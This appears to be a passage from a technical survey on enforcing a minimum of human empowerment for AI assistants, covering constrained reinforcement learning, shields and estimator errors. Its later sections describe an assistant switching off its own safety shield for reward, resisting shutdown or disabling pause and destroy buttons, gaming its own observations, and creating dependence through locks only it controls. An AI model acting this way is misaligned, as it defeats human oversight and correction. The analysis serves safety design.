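$V_r^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$, and $M^\pi(s)$ is the largest shortfall that will ever occur from there. A Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each state gives the same behavior only if the multiplier goes to infinity in every infeasible state. Letting the multiplier grow without limit is therefore appropriate in those states, but it does harm in the house because the same multiplier still applies after the builders have left.

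FAITH, from October 2026, avoids an explicit switch between the objectives. Given a proposed action $a_0$, its filter is trained to choose the action $a$ that minimizes

$$\|a-a_0\|^2+\lambda\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)+\delta\big),$$

where $Q$ is the predicted peak harm and $\delta$ is a safety margin. If no action is safe and $\lambda$ is large, the second term dominates. With exact minimization, the predicted harm then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions.

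Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that must stay within a strip while its reward pulls it outside. In 350 of the sampled starts, the point was already moving too fast to stop in time. FAITH braked immediately, and its peak harm averaged 0.15, the same as the exact solution's. An ordinary penalty with a weight of 100 did equally well from those starts. When they trained FAITH with a quarter of its usual maximum $\lambda$, the peak harm rose to 0.33, and the point almost always left the strip even from starts where it could have stayed inside.

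In another experiment, a simulated humanoid was pushed toward a region representing a person. In episodes where the humanoid entered the region under every method, it went about 40% less deep with FAITH than with no filter, and about 7% less deep than with the best competing filter. FAITH reduced the depth by letting the humanoid lose its balance and fall away from the person. The results varied a lot between episodes, so the small advantage over the other filter is weak evidence that FAITH is better.

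Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, apply the same split to learning from recorded data. Their method, FOCAL, estimates which recorded states are feasible, then trains the policy to raise reward in those states and reduce violations in the others. The designer therefore doesn't have to weigh reward against safety. FOCAL stayed within the safety limits on every task they evaluated.

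FOCAL would need changes before it could protect someone's options. It scores a state as −1 if there is no cost and 25 if there is any, so a person one room short of the minimum gets the same score as a person confined to one room. It also keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, which could prevent the assistant from finding an undemonstrated way to restore options.

Minimizing the peak shortfall is a poor way to protect a person's options anyway. Suppose the builders must close all the other rooms for one day next month. The peak shortfall is then 2 bits under every policy, so choosing Blocked every day until then scores no worse than choosing Partial. The peak also doesn't measure how long a loss lasts. One Blocked day and the loss of the only key to the person's room both have a peak of 2 bits, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the total shortfall is 2 bits for the Blocked day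 and 200 for the lost key.

### Putting a price on a lower floor

The designer can also let training lower the floor for a price. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy and the relaxation together. For an averaged floor with a quadratic price, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\ \bar r(\pi)-\alpha u^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar b(\pi)\ge f-u,$$

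where $\bar r$ and $\bar b$ are the average reward and options, $u$ is the number of bits by which the floor drops, and $\alpha$ sets the price. At the solution, the reward gained by lowering the floor slightly further equals the extra price. The multiplier settles at $2\alpha u$ instead of growing without limit.

The proof requires only that some policy strictly satisfy a relaxed version of the constraints. This is much easier to meet than the usual condition because the designer can relax the constraints by a large amount. The solutions for the house are as follows:

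| Price factor $\alpha$ | Normal floor after relaxation (bits) | Blocked days normally | Floor during the works (bits) | Multiplier during the works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.875 | 9 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 37% | 1 | 40 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 34% | 1 | 200 |

The table also shows that the floor drops even when the assistant could have kept it, which is a serious drawback. The quadratic penalty for a small relaxation is almost zero, so training always relaxes the floor by some amount. With $\alpha=4$, the person is confined on half of all normal days instead of a third.

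A constant penalty of 10 per bit, applied only for lowering the floor, would avoid this. The floor would stay at 2 bits in the normal house and drop to exactly 1 during the works. This is equivalent to capping the multiplier at 10, so it has the same weakness when task rewards are large. The convergence theorems also don't cover it, because they assume a smooth penalty.

In experiments by Ding and colleagues, a simulated robot's main task was to spend as much time as possible in one area, but it also had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two others. The minimums were unachievable. Without relaxation, the method produced a policy that ignored the main task, whereas with relaxation the robot divided its time among all three areas.

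### Ranking the limits

Relaxing the floor with a penalty still lets the assistant trade the human's options for reward. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) prevents this by ranking the goals in strict order. Its method builds on earlier proofs that, for convex problems, the augmented Lagrangian converges to the solution of the closest feasible problem. In that problem, the constraints are shifted by the smallest amount that makes them achievable, which is zero if they already are.

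The new method can rank two constraints by making the penalty on the lower-ranked one vanishingly small relative to the penalty on the higher-ranked one. It satisfies the higher-ranked constraint exactly, then minimizes violations of the lower-ranked one, and only then improves the main objective. The higher-ranked constraint has to be achievable on its own. In a home, that constraint might guarantee access to the bathroom and the front door, and the four-room floor would rank below it.

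A test of the method used a simulated car that learned from an imperfect driver. When a pedestrian stepped out, the car sometimes had to brake harder than its acceleration limit allowed.

| Driver or training method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Driver whose behavior the car imitated | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both limits with equal priority | 14% |
| Pedestrian safety ranked first | 0% |

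This is one toy experiment, and the convergence proof doesn't cover the neural network used in it. But the behavior is close to what a floor on options needs. During the building work, the assistant would choose Partial, because it earns the most reward among the plans with the least shortfall. The multiplier would still accumulate the unavoidable shortfall, so a designer who kept updating it in the home would have to reset it when the builders left.

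### Switching to a fallback controller

When no action satisfies every constraint, robots often switch to a simpler backup. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a humanoid with a learned walking policy in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. A filter enforced limits on joint positions, speeds, torques and self-collisions while changing the policy's commands as little as possible. On the real robot, the better of the filter's two variants cut violations from about 10 per second to 0.8.

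The filter failed to find a permitted command only on simulated uneven ground, where the limits sometimes conflicted. This happened in about 5% of cases for the variant that stayed close to the policy's torques and about 11% for the variant that stayed close to its accelerations. The researchers compared two fallbacks in 200 paired trials per controller. One damped the joints until the filter worked again, and the other went back to the walking policy with only its torque limits. Survival times did not differ significantly. The median was 10 to 11 seconds with every controller, and the median paired differences were below 0.35 seconds.

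The choice of fallback may still matter for an assistant. The ground was so difficult that hardly any controller lasted the full minute, which may have hidden differences between the fallbacks. The walking policy had also learned to respect most of the same limits, so returning to it was fairly safe. By contrast, a home assistant's task policy prefers Blocked, so returning to it during the works would confine the person every day. Standing still could be just as bad for someone who needs help with doors. A better fallback would be a separate policy trained only to restore the person's options.

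### Asking the person which limit to relax

Sometimes the assistant could keep the floor if the person allowed something it would otherwise avoid. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study a robot that doesn't know which side effects the person would accept, such as dirtying a carpet or moving a box. It asks about one side effect at a time until it finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. It never relaxes a limit without permission. Their earlier paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, covered only the case where the robot already has a safe plan and asks questions to find a better one.

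The robot chooses its questions by finding the minimal sets of forbidden changes that block every plan. It needs permission for at least one change from each set. Suppose the assistant could keep four rooms open during the works by moving the sofa and then either the person's papers or the guest bed. The blocking sets are the sofa alone, and the papers together with the bed.

In the paper's worked example, there is a 50% chance that the person will agree to moving the sofa and a 60% chance that they will grant each of the other permissions. Asking about the sofa first takes 1.7 questions on average. Asking for one of the other permissions first takes 2.24, because if the person later says no to moving the sofa, the earlier answers are useless.

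In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, simple rules for choosing questions came close to the minimum number of questions. Computing the exact best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, and the simple rules were much faster. The method assumes that permissions are independent of each other and that the person understands each question. It also needs someone to answer, so the assistant still needs a plan for what to do while it waits.

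### Which response suits a person's options?

The main difficulty is that many losses are irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that in most physical systems, an agent can't get from every state to every other, and the same is true of people's lives. If a fire permanently reduces the house to three rooms, the person's options fall to 1.58 bits. One constraint Heitzig and Potham suggest is that options must not fall below their starting value, which here is 3 bits. After the fire, that constraint could never be met again, so its multiplier would rise forever, and a shield enforcing it would block every further action.

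Later compensation is also a poor substitute for protection when losses are irreversible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a badly chosen reward. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. Similarly, 100 days of Open after the works don't restore anything the person permanently lost during the works.

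Minimizing total shortfall before considering reward handles both problems better. The designer computes

$$T(s)=\min_a\Big\{\ell(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,T(s')\Big\},$$

the smallest expected total shortfall from each state, and permits only the actions that achieve it. At least one action always does, so the assistant is never stuck. In a feasible state $T$ is zero, and the rule works like an ordinary shield. During the works it permits Open and Partial, and the assistant picks Partial. When the builders leave, the normal floor applies again the next morning, with no multiplier to unwind. After the fire, the assistant protects the three rooms that remain.

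A drawback of the strict order is that even 0.01 bits of empowerment would take priority over any amount of task reward. The designer could tolerate small losses, but would have to limit their total, since they add up over many days.

The total-shortfall rule also gives the assistant no reason to make the floor unattainable. Relaxing the floor automatically can give it one. Suppose a one-step filter stops enforcing the floor whenever every plan fails to meet it. The assistant then gains by choosing Stack, the furniture-piling plan from the shield example, because Stack leaves only Blocked for the next day, when the filter will no longer enforce the floor. The total-shortfall rule never permits Stack on a normal morning, because Stack leads to a 2-bit shortfall that Partial avoids.

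For a lasting loss, the assistant should ask the person to set a new floor, because total shortfall doesn't capture everything they might care about. Suppose the builders could finish in one day if the person stayed in one room, or in 100 days with two rooms open. The total shortfall is 2 bits for the one-day job and 100 bits for the 100-day job, so an assistant following the rule would choose the one-day job. The person might prefer the longer job, for example if they have a hospital appointment on the day they would have to stay in, so the assistant should ask before the builders start.

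## What happens when the estimate of a person's options is wrong?

If the estimate is too high, the assistant can leave the person with less empowerment than the minimum while every training record shows the minimum being met. If the estimate is too low, the assistant gives up reward unnecessarily, or no plan seems to meet the minimum. Most estimators of empowerment can err in both directions, and even one that is right on average becomes too optimistic once an assistant uses it to choose between plans.

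Most research on these estimators aims to maximize empowerment, which only requires ranking states correctly. Enforcing a minimum requires the estimate itself to be accurate, at least for plans close to that minimum.

### How do the estimators err?

| Estimator | Direction of error | Can it prove that the floor holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | None beyond errors in the model | Yes, if the model is right |
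| Counting sampled outcomes | Too low if outcomes are certain, often too high if they are random | Only if outcomes are certain |
| Variational lower bound | Too low | Yes, with enough fresh data |
| Contrastive lower bound | Too low, with a fixed cap | Yes, with enough fresh data |
| Difference of two contrastive scores | Either | No |
| Gaussian approximation | Either | No |
| Variance of final positions | Either, and not in bits | No |

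#### Exact calculation

If the designer knows how likely each outcome is after each action sequence, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute empowerment to any accuracy. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes the steps. The algorithm first gives every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome, raises the probability of the sequences that differ most, and repeats. At every round, the true empowerment lies between the average of these differences and the largest of them, so the designer knows the largest possible error.

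In one example, 99 out of 100 actions lead to the same outcome and the last one leads to another. When all actions are equally likely, the estimate is 0.08 bits and the upper limit is 6.6 bits. A single update makes the two outcomes equally likely, and the estimate and the upper limit both become 1 bit, which is correct.

The answer is exact only for the model, and the model includes an assumption about noise. In a continuous world without noise, every action leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is always at its maximum. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little artificial noise, and its size affects the result. If a person controls one quantity, such as their position along a hallway, and the noise is Gaussian, they have

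$$\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\text{variance due to the person's actions}}{\text{variance due to noise}}\Big)\ \text{bits}.$$

A signal-to-noise ratio of 15 gives an empowerment estimate of 2 bits. If the designer halves the standard deviation of the assumed noise, the ratio becomes 60 and the estimate for the same person rises to 2.97 bits.

Learned models can introduce this error by themselves. To predict several steps ahead, Jung and colleagues feed the average prediction for each step into the next and ignore its uncertainty, which tends to understate the final variance. They consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use, which may be true for ranking states. But if each of four steps adds the same noise and nothing dampens it, the method reports a quarter of the true variance, and a person with 2 bits again appears to have 2.97.

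#### Counting sampled outcomes

The simplest way to estimate a person's options is to simulate many random action sequences and take the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Du and colleagues did this with 1,000 sequences for the more accurate of their two gridworld measures. If the same sequence always leads to the same outcome, the count can be too low but never too high, because every outcome counted is one the person can reach. For example, if only one exact sequence of ten moves leads to a room, and each move has four choices, 1,000 random sequences have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

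If outcomes are random, the count can be far too high. Suppose the assistant carries the person to one of four rooms at random, whatever the person does. The count is four outcomes, or 2 bits, which meets the floor, but the person's actual empowerment is 0 bits.

Estimating the probabilities from data and then computing mutual information avoids this mistake, but it still tends to overestimate influence when data are scarce, because chance patterns look like influence. With eight actions, eight outcomes and 200 observations, someone with no influence appears to have nearly 0.2 bits on average.

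#### Guessing the action from the outcome

A variational lower bound comes from training a network $q$ to guess what the person did from the state that resulted:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{q(A\mid S',s)}{p(A\mid s)}\Big].$$

The bound gets closer to the true value as the guesses improve. If the person picks one of eight rooms at random, a perfect guesser gives 3 bits, while a guesser that always assigns 50% probability to the right choice gives $\log_2(0.5\times 8)=2$ bits. The bound also underestimates empowerment if the person's choices in the data are not the most informative ones. However, the bound holds only for the true average, and a network that has memorized its training examples can score above the true value on them, so the designer should evaluate $q$ on data it wasn't trained on.

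Variational bounds can be so loose that they completely miss how empowerment varies between states. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared their method with four earlier ones based on variational bounds or similar objectives. All five correctly showed that a ball has the most empowerment in the middle of a box. For a pendulum, only theirs and one other came close to the known pattern. They normalized the empowerment maps before comparing them, and they note that the earlier methods' outputs are on different scales. A floor of 2 bits would therefore require different amounts of actual empowerment depending on the estimator.

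#### Contrastive estimates

A contrastive estimator learns to pick the future that really followed an action out of $K$ candidates. If $g$ is the learned score, the estimate is

$$\hat I=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{e^{g(a,s^+)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{g(a,s_j)}}\Big]\ \le\ \log_2 K.$$

The cap exists because the real future $s^+$ is one of the $K$ candidates, so the fraction can't exceed $K$. With 256 candidates, no estimate can be above 8 bits. Estimates are also too low when the true value is near the cap. For a person choosing between eight rooms, the true value is 3 bits, but a perfect score function gives about 2.25 bits with 8 candidates and 2.98 with 256.

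The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a different quantity. Its candidates come from many situations, so a high score may only show that the current state predicts the future well. To remove the state's contribution, the method subtracts a second score that ignores the person's action, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. The paper notes that the result may be off by an unknown constant, which doesn't affect maximization. It would matter for a floor, because if the estimate is 0.5 bits too high, a 2-bit floor guarantees only 1.5 bits.

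*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) extends this approach to agents that act through text. Its estimator, EELMA, converts observations and actions into numerical representations and again subtracts one score from another. EELMA measures the language model's own effective empowerment, not a person's, but an estimator for people who work with a text-based assistant would probably be similar.

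The tests used text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where reference values could be computed directly. A language model reworded the descriptions so that the same state appeared in many different phrasings. The table gives average effective empowerment in bits.

| Method | Grid world | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA | 0.149 | 0.223 |
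| EELMA, reworded descriptions | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Direct counting, reworded descriptions | 0.011 | 0.082 |

EELMA ranked individual states well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 against the reference. But its average was 11% too high in the grid world and 24% too low in the puzzle, so a designer could not correct it with one fixed adjustment. Its accuracy on the reworded puzzle is also unclear, because another comparison in the paper gives a typical error of 0.127 bits there, which is hard to reconcile with an average 0.27 bits below the reference.

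When an agent typed invalid login details, the estimate averaged −0.094 bits, which must be wrong because mutual information can't be negative. A positive error of the same size would look like a normal reading.

Other estimates were too high because of which outcomes were counted. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted these as influence. An assistant that answered each of a person's commands with a different error message could presumably meet an empowerment floor. More data would not correct the estimate, because the commands do determine the messages, so the designer would have to leave error messages out of the state.

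Asking a language model to rate empowerment is no substitute for estimating it in bits, because a rating without a unit can't be used to enforce a minimum set in bits. Song and colleagues report that a prompted model overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25, but that factor means little because the model answered on a scale from 0 to 10 and the reference was in bits.

#### Gaussian approximations

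Empowerment is easy to compute if outcomes are a linear function of the person's actions plus Gaussian noise. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to find a representation in which this is roughly true, and their method also works from images. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) instead start with what happens if nobody acts and approximate how small actions would change it. They use the resulting empowerment estimates to study how groups of agents behave, but don't compare them with exact values.

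The linear approximation can underestimate or overestimate a person's options. If a door opens only with a firm push, small pushes have no effect, so the approximation leaves out the person's ability to open it. If a wall stops the person after one meter, the approximation may count positions beyond the wall as reachable. The estimate also depends on the scale of the coordinates, which is uncertain when the representation is learned. If the network doubled all the coordinates and the assumed noise stayed the same, the estimate could rise by nearly 1 bit per dimension without any change in the house.

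#### The variance proxy

For their Lunar Lander study, Du and colleagues needed a much faster estimate, so they used the variance of the final positions in ten random flights. This proxy assumes that noise is small and the same everywhere. It measures how spread out the final positions are rather than how many options the person has. Two rooms 10 meters apart give a variance of 25, while eight rooms in a row, 1 meter apart, give 5.25, although the person has 1 bit of empowerment in the first case and 3 bits in the second. With only ten flights, the variance estimate also has a standard error of about 47% if positions are roughly Gaussian.

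They measured how much using the proxy hurts performance in the gridworld where blocks trap a simulated person. The table compares the proxy with the count from 1,000 sequences, with 100 trials for each method. Mean steps are for successful trials only.

| Person's position | Measure | Success | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Count | 100% | 5.24 |
| Corner | Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 |
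| Center | Count | 100% | 4.8 |
| Center | Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |

The proxy made people in the corner take 68% more steps. Its occasional failures have been attributed to the inaccurate measure, which can lead the assistant to block the goal. The proxy did much worse on harder problems, although its speed seems to justify the occasional failures on easier ones. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested it in gridworlds with more blocks, where the assistant did worse than a random one. In a cooperative cooking game with a cramped kitchen, it earned 5 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant.

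### Which errors can a floor tolerate?

A minimum on empowerment can tolerate underestimates much better than overestimates. If the minimum is 2 bits and a valid lower bound on the person's empowerment is above that, the minimum is met, however loose the bound is. An upper bound above 2 bits doesn't show this, because the true value could still be below 2 bits.

This makes the designer's job easier, because proving that a floor holds doesn't require finding all of the person's options. It is enough to show that the person can reliably reach a few. Suppose a tester names one of $N$ rooms at random and the person gets there except in a fraction $e$ of attempts. The person then has at least

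$$\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)\ \text{bits},$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. Four rooms without any failures prove 2 bits. With 5% failures, four rooms prove only 1.63 bits, and the person needs access to six rooms to prove 2. This test works for a house but would be hard to run for larger parts of someone's life.

Overestimates are also harder to notice than underestimates. If the estimator estimates Partial at 1.7 bits instead of 2, the assistant switches to Open and earns no reward, and the designer will probably investigate the loss. If it estimates a three-room plan at 2.1 bits instead of 1.58, the assistant keeps earning reward and the log shows no violations.

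An underestimate becomes a serious problem when it comes from a cap on the estimate. A contrastive bound with 256 candidates can't exceed 8 bits, so if a designer sets a 10-bit floor, every plan will seem to fall at least 2 bits short. A Lagrange multiplier would rise without limit and a shield would block every plan, even if the person had 20 bits of empowerment. Using 1,024 candidates would raise the cap to 10 bits, but the designer would need well over that number because estimates are too low near the cap.

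### Why the plan that passes is often an overestimate

Suppose an assistant considers twenty plans that each leave the person with 1.5 bits of empowerment, and the floor is 2 bits. The estimator is right on average, with independent Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. A given plan passes if its error is above +0.5 bits, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one plan passes is $1-0.84^{20}$, or about 97%. The highest of the twenty estimates averages about 2.4 bits, so on average the plan with the highest estimate appears to be 0.4 bits above the floor.

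A safety margin reduces this risk. The table shows the results when the assistant accepts only plans whose estimate exceeds the floor by more than the margin.

| Margin (bits) | At least one of twenty 1.5-bit plans passes | A 2.5-bit plan passes | A 3-bit plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 3% | 16% | 50% |

The necessary margin grows slowly with the number of plans. With 1,000 bad plans, a margin of 1 bit lets at least one through 74% of the time, and raising the margin to 1.5 bits reduces this to about 3%.

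It is better to measure more accurately where possible. If the assistant averages 16 independent measurements of each plan, the standard deviation falls to 0.125 bits. Even with no margin, the chance that any of the twenty plans passes is below 0.1%, while a 2.5-bit plan almost always passes.

Training selects in the same way on a much larger scale, because the algorithm tries many policies and moves toward those that score well. If a learned estimator consistently overrates some situations, training will tend to favor policies that lead to them, and measuring again with the same network will repeat the error. The assistant may also be able to affect the measurement. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an agent able to restrict the information in its own observations could do so to raise its reward.

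### How does each method respond to noise and bias?

#### Lagrange multipliers

With a floor on average options, Lagrangian training handles random noise well because errors above and below the true value cancel. Over 300 days, daily errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits shift the average by only about 0.03 bits. Bias doesn't cancel, so if the estimator overestimates every plan in the three-plan house by 0.5 bits, the person actually averages 1.5 bits, and the assistant uses Blocked on half of all days instead of a third.

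A limit on shortfall provides less of this protection, because errors above the floor no longer cancel errors below it. Partial has no true shortfall, but with the same noise, its measured shortfall averages 0.2 bits, which uses up the 0.2-bit limit from the earlier example. With a limit of zero, the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes about 15, the assistant switches from Partial to Open, which has a measured shortfall of only 0.004 bits. This switch is caused entirely by noise and lowers the assistant's reward by 3 per day.

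#### Tail constraints

Chance constraints and CVaR are more sensitive to estimation errors, because a few large errors look like a few large losses. Partial would seem to break the floor on half of all days, so it would fail a 10% chance constraint. Its estimated CVaR over the worst 10% would be 0.88 bits, although the true value is 0. The assistant would need about 77 independent measurements per day to bring that estimate below 0.1 bits.

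Successful training can also bias a learned estimate of risk. Günster and colleagues point out that a robot with limited memory gradually loses its examples of violations as its behavior gets safer, so it may start to underestimate the risk. Their method prevents this by keeping a separate, smaller memory of failures. An assistant that rarely confines anyone would need a similar memory of failures.

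#### Shields

A shield acts on single estimates, so one error can break the floor. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the three-room plan passes a 2-bit check about 20% of the time. A shield that measures again every morning will permit the plan on about six days a month. If it instead measures once and stores the result, it has about a 20% chance of permitting the plan every day, and otherwise blocks it every day.

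The selection effect also applies to a shield that looks ahead, because its recursion picks the action with the highest estimate in each future state. Suppose a future state offers four plans that each leave 1.5 bits. With the same noise, the highest of the four estimates averages slightly above 2 bits, so the state looks feasible. The shield may then permit an action that leads there, and the person will fall below the floor whichever plan the assistant picks.

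### Ensembles and tests on fresh data

A fixed margin is the same size however uncertain the estimate is. The designer can instead train an ensemble of estimators and accept a plan only if every estimate is above the floor. If five estimators make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the chance that any of the twenty 1.5-bit plans passes falls to about 0.2%, and a 2.5-bit plan passes 42% of the time. Both results are better than with a 1-bit margin.

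If all five estimators make the same errors, the ensemble doesn't help, and the chance is 97% again. Real ensembles are somewhere in between. When Song and colleagues trained EELMA with three random seeds for one model on a shopping site, they got 0.600, 0.578 and 0.481 bits. The spread shows how much the result depends on randomness in training, but it can't reveal an error that all three share, such as counting error messages as options.

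A high-confidence test checks the finished policy on data not used in training. Suppose the designer takes 30 independent measurements with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the designer can be 95% confident that the true average is at least 2 bits when the measured average is at least 2.16 bits. If the designer assumes only that each measurement is between 0 and 3 bits, the measured average must be at least 2.67 bits for the same confidence.

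A policy trained to meet the floor exactly would pass the Gaussian test only 5% of the time. The designer should therefore train with a higher floor than the test requires. A policy with a true average of 2.3 bits would pass more than 90% of the time. If no new policy passes, the assistant should keep using one that passed earlier.

The selection effect returns if the designer keeps submitting new policies until one passes. With a 5% error rate, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of twenty policies exactly at the limit will pass. Dividing the error rate by the number of planned attempts fixes this. For twenty attempts, this correction raises the required average from 2.16 to about 2.28 bits.

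Confidence tests like these account only for random error. If the estimator is 0.5 bits too high, a policy with 1.8 bits will seem to have 2.3, and collecting more data will only increase statistical confidence in the wrong answer. To find a bias, the designer needs a check that doesn't use the estimator, and could compare the estimates with exact calculations in small model houses or ask people to reach rooms chosen at random. The designer could then use the largest overestimate found as an additional margin, though overestimates in a real home may be larger.

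### What does caution cost?

The main problem is that the assistant rejects good plans. In the three-plan house, with a 1-bit margin and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, Open passes on half of all mornings and Partial on about 2%. On about 49% of mornings, no plan passes. The floor then looks unattainable, even though Open gives the person 3 bits. A shield without a fallback would have no action to permit on those mornings.

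Caution can also slow learning. Günster and colleagues found that their uncertainty-aware method was safer during training but learned more slowly on tasks where the best policy already satisfied the constraints. On tasks where reward and safety conflicted, it learned faster and was safer.

The designer can reduce this problem by setting the floor between the values of acceptable and unacceptable plans. In the house, three rooms give 1.58 bits and four give 2, with no possible value in between, so the best floor is halfway, at 1.79 bits. With 16 measurements per plan, the assistant would correctly accept a four-room plan about 95% of the time and correctly reject a three-room plan equally often. A larger home has more possible values close together, so the measurements would have to be more accurate.

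When no plan passes, the designer should measure the best candidate again before concluding that no plan can meet the floor. If 16 new measurements of Open average 3 bits, the problem is the margin or the noise, and relaxing the floor would give up protection the assistant could have provided.

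## Do the guarantees hold once the assistant works with real people?

The guarantees carry over to real people only if four assumptions hold. The home must respond to the assistant's actions as it did in training or in the shield's model. The person must behave the way the designer assumed, which real people often won't. The measure must still count the options that matter to that person. And if the floor relies on a check while the assistant runs, the assistant must not be able to switch that check off.

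### What is still watching after training?

Several of the methods in earlier sections do all their work during training. The table shows what remains afterwards.

| Method | What runs after training | If the home changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training, chance or CVaR constraint | The policy alone | Nothing reacts |
| Lagrange multiplier that keeps updating | The policy and the measurement | The price rises once a shortfall appears |
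| Running budget | The policy, the measurement and a record of past shortfall | The policy turns cautious as the budget runs down |
| Shield | The policy, the measurement and a model of the home | The shield blocks harmful actions if its model includes the change |

Suppose a door in the three-plan house jams after training and cuts off two rooms. The Partial plan now leaves two rooms open (1 bit), and the Open plan leaves six (about 2.6 bits). A policy trained with a shortfall limit of zero keeps choosing Partial, so the person is 1 bit below the floor every day and nothing records the shortfall.

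Updating the multiplier wouldn't help in this case. Partial never had a shortfall in training, so the policy learned to prefer it to Open whatever the multiplier's value. The multiplier would rise every day, but the plan would stay the same. Updating the multiplier during deployment is useful only if the policy has already learned a response that works in the new conditions. A shield that counts the open rooms each morning would reject Partial, but one that relies on results stored before the door jammed would permit it.

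### Could the assistant switch off its own guard?

In the house, the assistant would gain 9 more reward per day by turning off the shield, because it could then choose Blocked instead of Partial. The feasibility calculation from the shield section would not prevent this, because it checks only whether some policy could meet the floor. Always choosing Open could do so even with the shield off, although this assistant would choose Blocked. The designer therefore has to forbid the "shield off" state explicitly or, better, run the shield on hardware the assistant can't reach.

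A floor can also give the assistant a reason to resist being switched off. A person who can't open doors alone might have 3 bits of empowerment with the assistant's help and 0 without it. If the floor is 2 bits, switching the assistant off would leave the person 2 bits short, so an assistant under a strict floor would have to prevent the shutdown.

Heitzig and Potham derive a similar result for a robot that maximizes human power and can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press it or loses too much power while the robot is paused. In one numerical example, the person has a baseline of 100 bits while the robot is active and 90 while it is paused. The robot disables the pause button if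 it expects the person to press it more than about one time in 11.

A designer can remove this incentive by counting only the losses that the assistant causes, as the earlier rule does by comparing the assistant's action with standing still. If the person presses the button and the assistant doesn't interfere, that rule counts no shortfall against the assistant.

### When people don't behave as modeled

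The assistant's model of the person affects which states it expects and, for goal-based power, the measurement itself. In the earlier example, a person with 19 options has about 2.4 bits of goal-based power. If tiredness or illness lowers their reliability $\beta_h$ from 3 to 2, the same options give them only about 0.7 bits, well below a 2-bit floor. Cutting the menu to six options raises this to about 1.1 bits, the most any menu can give, so the floor can no longer be met even though nothing in the home has changed.

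If the person's goals change, the damage may be smaller, because neither measure depends on what the person currently wants. But a measure that counts only rooms would not protect someone who takes up gardening from an assistant that blocks the garden gate.

People also learn from how the assistant treats them. Someone who has found the garden gate blocked many times may stop trying it. If the assistant then stops blocking the gate, their empowerment goes back up, even if they never find out that the gate is clear. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* simulates people who follow fixed route-planning rules, and leaves adaptation to repeated disempowerment for future work.

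The studies with real participants are too short to show slow changes like this. In Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, participants flew 50 episodes with each copilot, and the programmers in the language study described below spent 15 minutes with each assistant.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate world models, particularly of human behavior, and so lead to wishful thinking. This seems a serious risk for a minimum on empowerment. If the model overestimates how well people cope, the minimum will permit more restrictive plans, which often earn more reward.

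Knowing what the assistant will do helps people. Heitzig and Potham prove this for a single perfectly rational person: a robot maximizing human power does at least as well if it commits in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it. A floor could be such a commitment if people understood it and could rely on it.

### Options that vanish when the assistant stops

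An assistant could install electronic locks that only it can operate, and open any door when the person asks. While it is running, the person can reach all 8 rooms and has 3 bits of empowerment. If it crashes, they are stuck in one room with 0 bits. Checking the minimum only while the assistant is running would not reveal this problem before a crash.

People can become dependent on an assistant even when nothing locks them in. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe users of the chatbot Claude who asked it whether to shower or eat first and worried about reaching their message limits. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's other sources of support had collapsed.

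Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might fail. In the milder version, it assumes that at each step it might break down and do nothing, temporarily or permanently. In the harsher version, it assumes a small chance of becoming corrupted and working to reduce human power from then on. They also mention assuming that it might start acting at random. They propose this for a robot that softly maximizes human power and have not tested it.

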